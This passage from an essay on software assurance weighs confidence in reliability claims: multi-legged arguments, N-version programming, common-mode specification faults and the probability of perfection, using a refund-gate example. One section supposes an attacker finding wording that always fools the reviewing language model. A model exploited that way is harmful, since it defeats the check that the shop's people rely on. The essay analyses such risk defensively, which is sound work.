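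The engineers also don't know *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> exactly. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) offers a rule for this: "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose the engineers are 95% confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is below 0.01 and 90% confident that *p*<sub>B</sub> is below 0.05. They can then be at least 85% confident that the product is below 0.0005.

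### When an attacker picks the inputs

The 1% in this example holds only for the mix of payments in the tests. An attacker who finds wording that always fools the reviewing model raises *p*<sub>A</sub> to 1 and the bound to

1 × 0.05 = 0.05

The gate's contribution doesn't change, because a perfect gate has no bad input for an attacker to find. As Strigini and Povyakalo point out, a failure rate depends on how often each input occurs, but a claim of perfection carries over to any use with the same range of inputs and the same required responses.

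The 5% is now the chance that the gate has any hole. Attackers can also target the proof's premises, for instance by looking for a route around the gate, so the engineers have to account for this when they estimate the 5%.

Random tests may do little to reduce this risk. Suppose the engineers think it equally likely that the gate is perfect and that it contains a bypass for one order number, like fault (c). If the gate passes 10,000 tests with uniformly chosen order numbers, the probability that it is perfect rises from 50% to 50.00006%. A former employee who knows about any such bypass still has almost a 50% chance of success. A proof that covers every order number would help far more.

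### When two pieces of evidence are independent

Here, two pieces of evidence are independent if learning that one is misleading would give no reason to distrust the other. Having different authors does not guarantee this. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. If they did, a system could run several versions and use the majority output.

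Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million tests, according to Ganssle, who writes about embedded software. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) report in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the versions were individually very reliable, but that several failed on the same input far more often than they would if their failures were independent. The experiment covered only one programming problem. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and Knight and Leveson published a reply. Later experiments also found that we cannot assume separate versions fail independently.

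A likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and on no others. Each program then has a failure rate of one in 1,000. If failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million inputs. The actual rate is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. The second program still helps, because both fail together only a tenth as often as either fails alone.

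The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, because language models make them cheap to write. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than versions written by 27 people. Likewise, if a model writes both a component and its tests, the two may share mistakes.

*The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) compares an argument with two "legs", such as testing and formal verification, to a system with two versions. People expect the two legs together to justify more confidence than either alone. How much more depends on how far the doubts about one leg overlap with the doubts about the other.

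*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example in which tests and static analysis (examining code without running it) both support the claim that a program has no unreachable code. The doubt is 5% for the tests and 10% for the analysis. If the doubts are independent, they multiply to 0.5%, which gives 99.5% confidence. But if the engineers are only 90% confident that the two methods are diverse enough, overall confidence falls to about 89.5%, less than the 95% that the tests alone seemed to provide. The method is deliberately cautious here, because overlap alone could not make the combined evidence weaker than the tests.

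Multiplying doubts makes sense only when each leg supports the whole claim. If every part of an argument has to hold, the doubts accumulate. Barrett and colleagues examined a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect the attack, revise the safety case and then remove the system, and the researchers were 48% confident in the first step, 81% in the second and 56% in the third. The second and third figures are conditional on the previous step succeeding, so the confidence in the whole claim is the product of all three, about 22%.

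### How one wrong specification defeats a proof and a test

The refund gate's theorem and test oracle come from the same written rule, which omits store credit. A gate that issues too much store credit can therefore satisfy the theorem and pass the tests, even though proof and testing are very different methods.

Suppose the engineers' doubt about the test evidence is 5% and their doubt about the proof is 10%, as in the example above, but that 4 percentage points of each come from the possibility that the rule is wrong. More tests and a better proof cannot bring the combined doubt below 4%. If the remaining doubts are independent, it is

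0.04 + 0.96 × (0.01/0.96) × (0.06/0.96) ≈ 0.041

This is eight times the 0.5% that the engineers would get by multiplying the two doubts.

Testing also becomes less informative when the specification is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby model a program and a test oracle that depend on the same specification. In their invented figures, the oracle is right 95% of the time if the specification is right, but only 2% of the time if it is wrong. An incorrect program passes the tests with probability 5% if the oracle is right and 30% if it is wrong. The chance that an incorrect program passes is therefore 6.25% if the specification is right and 29.5% if it is wrong.

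Littlewood and Rushby allow for shared faults by adding a term *C*, the probability that something common to both channels is wrong. The bound becomes *C* + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>. If the reviewing model and the gate follow the same written rule, and there is a 4% chance that the rule is wrong, the bound rises from 0.0005 to 0.0405. For well-designed safety systems, Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting *C* to 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is also the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common faults.

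Their paper describes two flights affected by such problems. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had selected the fuel computer it rated healthiest, but that computer could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed, so the same mistaken health test disabled both the control and the warning.

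On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor had followed its specification, so proving that it did so would not have prevented this.

Evidence that wasn't derived from the specification can expose errors in it. AWS found seven differences caused by its authorization specification only when it compared the new engine with the old one on live requests. The finance staff's list of all the ways to give value back to a customer can do the same for the refund gate, because nobody derived it from the written rule.

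### Whether anyone can justify the numbers

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Aircraft software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/*N* rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Running several versions of the software doesn't solve the problem, because their failures may not be independent.

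Rushby and colleagues accept that tests alone cannot do this. In their account, the assurance work supports a high probability of perfection, and the tests only have to show that the risk is tolerable for a while if the software is imperfect. A new aircraft type may make 1,000 test flights before certification and 100 million or more flights over its lifetime. At certification, the regulator needs evidence only for the first few months of a small fleet. Flights without a failure in those months then support the next period, which has more flights. A shop could do the same by having the gate handle only a small share of its refunds at first.

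This reply depends on θ, the probability of imperfection, and there is little data for estimating it. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a value between one in 100 and one in 10,000 is credible for a simple, thoroughly verified component, but they admit that nobody has experience in assessing such figures. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. Experts in critical software see few products and rarely learn a product's true failure rate, and even decades without a failure don't prove that a program was perfect.

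Strigini (2025) says in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind dependability claims are "so often wrong", and Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in and around three verified systems. Anyone who proposes a θ close to 1 for a whole deployed system therefore needs good reasons.

Researchers have proposed several ways to improve the estimates. Rushby and colleagues would ask certifiers to consider 100 systems that met a given set of objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of a particular kind of flaw. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating records of earlier, similar systems. In a paper on two-channel systems, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", which makes the claim easier to support.

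Engineers can also check how much their uncertainty about θ matters. After 10,000 passed tests, the worst-case failure rate is 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> for θ = 0.1 and 3.9 × 10<sup>−6</sup> for θ = 0.9. If engineers would accept the gate at the higher rate, they don't need to settle the value of θ. This works only for ordinary use, because the result against an attacker depends almost entirely on θ.

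Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, object to numerical confidence more generally. They examined 12 methods and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents usually offered a plausible example instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. In one published example, a system is safe if its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list and the list is complete. When Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence that the list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

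Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their own method multiplies by the confidence in the list, so the result would fall from 76.5% to 0.009%. Other counterexamples are harder to answer with arithmetic. If an argument has 20 equally weighted parts, 19 with 99% confidence and one with 10%, averaging gives about 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend averaging for some arguments, but they say engineers should have rejected this one before calculating anything. In Assurance 2.0, people first judge whether the argument is logically sound and look for defeaters, and they add numbers only if the case passes both checks.

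This order prevents a good average from hiding a broken argument, but it makes the result depend mostly on qualitative judgement. Graydon and Holloway's complaint about missing experiments still stands, since Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the new method with invented figures. They also report that few of the practitioners surveyed and interviewed were enthusiastic about numerical methods.

Verbal and numerical estimates of risk can both mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can meaningfully quantify reliability in some cases, but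 that doing so is unlikely to be practical in all of them.

Engineers can defend these numbers more easily when they use them for comparison. Barrett and colleagues note that Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values. The refund gate's engineers made up the figures of 5%, 2%, 1% and 3% for their doubts, so they shouldn't advertise an 89% probability of perfection. But the figures can help them decide what to do next. If a review by the finance staff halved the doubt about the specification, the total doubt would fall from 11% to 8.5%. Removing all doubt about the compiler and runtime would reduce it only to 10%.
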